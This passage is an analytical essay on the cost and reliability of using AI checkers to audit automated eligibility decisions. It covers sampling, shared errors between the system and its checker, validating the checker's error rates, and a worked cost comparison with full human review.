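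A benefit agency with old eligibility software may be able to check its decisions with a far more accurate system. An AI developer testing its newest model may find it harder to get such a checker. Letting the checker make the agency's decisions instead could cost too much per case or make refusals harder to explain. The agency would also then need a new checker, and might not find one better than the system it had just adopted.

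To estimate the error rate, the agency only needs to run the checker on a sample of decisions. Labelling a million decisions at 10 cents each costs 100,000 euros, more than the 91,250 euros for 1,825 human reviews at 50 euros each. Labelling 50,000 costs 5,000 euros and is almost as useful. With the checker from the example, the agency would then need about 1,160 human reviews and would save around 28,000 euros compared with human review alone.

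The possible saving is much larger if the agency wants a separate estimate for each of 50 sites. This takes about 83,600 reviews and costs 4.2 million euros in total, so halving the reviews would save 2.1 million. But people still have to review cases at every site, because the checker's bias may differ between sites.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

If an agency reviews only the cases on which the system and the checker disagree, it will miss every error they share. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of a million yes-or-no decisions. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 2,500 decisions. If the checker also makes half of the system's errors, both will be wrong on 25,000.

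Two programs are likely to make the same errors when they learn from similar data, read the same incomplete file or follow the same mistaken rule. A second program written to Robodebt's specification would also have averaged people's incomes and confirmed the debts. The five Stanford models have different designs, which should help, but Fang and colleagues found that the monitor failed mostly on scans that radiologists also find hard, such as those with very faint bleeding. Even a person giving a second opinion on these scans may make the same errors.

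A checker can also depend on the people whose work it is supposed to replace. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read radiologists' reports and compare them with the results of a product that detects brain bleeds. The study covered 332,809 scans from 37 practices. In 200 randomly chosen cases that radiologists reviewed, the language model was nearly always right about whether there was a bleed. But the radiologists, who had the product's help, found only 93.6% of bleeds. As in the Assess-AI registry, a bleed that both the product and the radiologist miss counts as agreement.

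Shared errors can even make a worse product look better. Suppose a checker is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Product A is right on the same 80 and 5 others, and product B on the same 80 and 15 others. When the checker is wrong, it agrees with a product only if the product is wrong too, so it agrees with A on 95 cases and with B on 85, although B is more accurate. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when decisions have two possible answers and every product is right on all the cases the checker gets right.

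Prediction-powered inference gives an unbiased estimate even when the checker makes the same errors as the program it checks, because the human sample reveals those errors. Shared errors do reduce the number of reviews the agency saves. Reviewers should judge each case before they see either program's answer, because the method fails if they simply follow the software. When an agency uses a checker to select cases for review, it can't correct for shared errors unless people also review some of the cases the checker didn't flag.

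### The cost of validating the checker

An agency might hope to avoid a human sample by using error rates that someone else has measured for the same checker. Let d be the share of errors it finds, w the share of correct decisions it wrongly flags, and q the share of all decisions it flags. The true error rate is then

p = (q − w)/(d − w)

A difference of about two percentage points in how often the checker flags correct decisions is enough to make a good office look like a bad one. The checker in the example finds 80% of errors and flags 4.2% of correct decisions. If it flags 8% of all decisions in another office, the formula gives an error rate of 5%. But if that office's files are simpler and the checker flags only 2% of correct decisions there, the true error rate is 7.7%. If it flags 6% of correct decisions, the true rate is 2.7%.

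An AI judge's error rates can differ from one set of images to another. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two AI judges to look for wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images for testing image-recognition software. For images from sources other than ImageNet, the estimated share of wrong labels ranged from 42% to 87% when the researchers used the judges' error rates on other image sets, and was 48% when they used error rates measured against human labels for the collection itself. With one person's labels as the reference, the judges found about two-thirds of the wrong labels in these sources but almost none in a related collection.

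*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing methods either treat an AI judge's answers as true or apply rough corrections, without modelling how reliable the judge is.

Measuring d takes many more reviews than measuring w, because errors are rare. At an error rate of 5%, staff have to review 2,000 random decisions to find about 100 errors, which is enough to estimate d to within about eight percentage points. At 50 euros per review, this costs 100,000 euros. The same sample also gives the overall error rate, so the agency doesn't have to pay for a second one. But it has to repeat at least some of the reviews when the system, the checker or the mix of cases changes. If the checker is a vendor's language model, it may change without any decision by the agency.

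### Comparing the cost with human review

A fair comparison would give the same cases to people with and without the software, and measure both the hours they took and the errors they found. Shin and Hwang did not time coders working without their program. The study of bowel-disease records comes closer because it timed the work with and without AI assistance, but a clinician still checked every record. The largest savings come from cases that nobody opens, and errors in those cases go unnoticed.

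An example with the earlier numbers shows how much depends on those errors. A system makes a million decisions, 5% of them wrong. A review costs 5 euros, and reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see but spoil 1% of the correct decisions. The checker costs 10 cents per decision plus 100,000 euros for validation, and wrongly flags 40,000 correct decisions:

| | People check everything | Checker finds 80% of errors | Checker finds 40% of errors |
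|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reviews | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Total cost, euros | 5,000,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 |
| Errors corrected | 35,000 | 28,000 | 14,000 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 9,500 | 400 | 400 |
| Net improvement | 25,500 | 27,600 | 13,600 |

With the better checker, the agency pays about an eighth of what it would pay for people to check everything, and slightly more decisions end up correct because reviewers see far fewer correct ones that they could wrongly change. Reviewers may also miss fewer errors, since half the cases they open now contain one. Compared with using the weaker checker, having people check everything leaves 11,900 more decisions correct, at an extra cost of about 378 euros each. That is worthwhile only if a wrong decision does more than 378 euros of harm. The weaker checker would also look cheaper in the agency's accounts, and the agency would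 learn that it finds half as many errors only by having people review unflagged cases.
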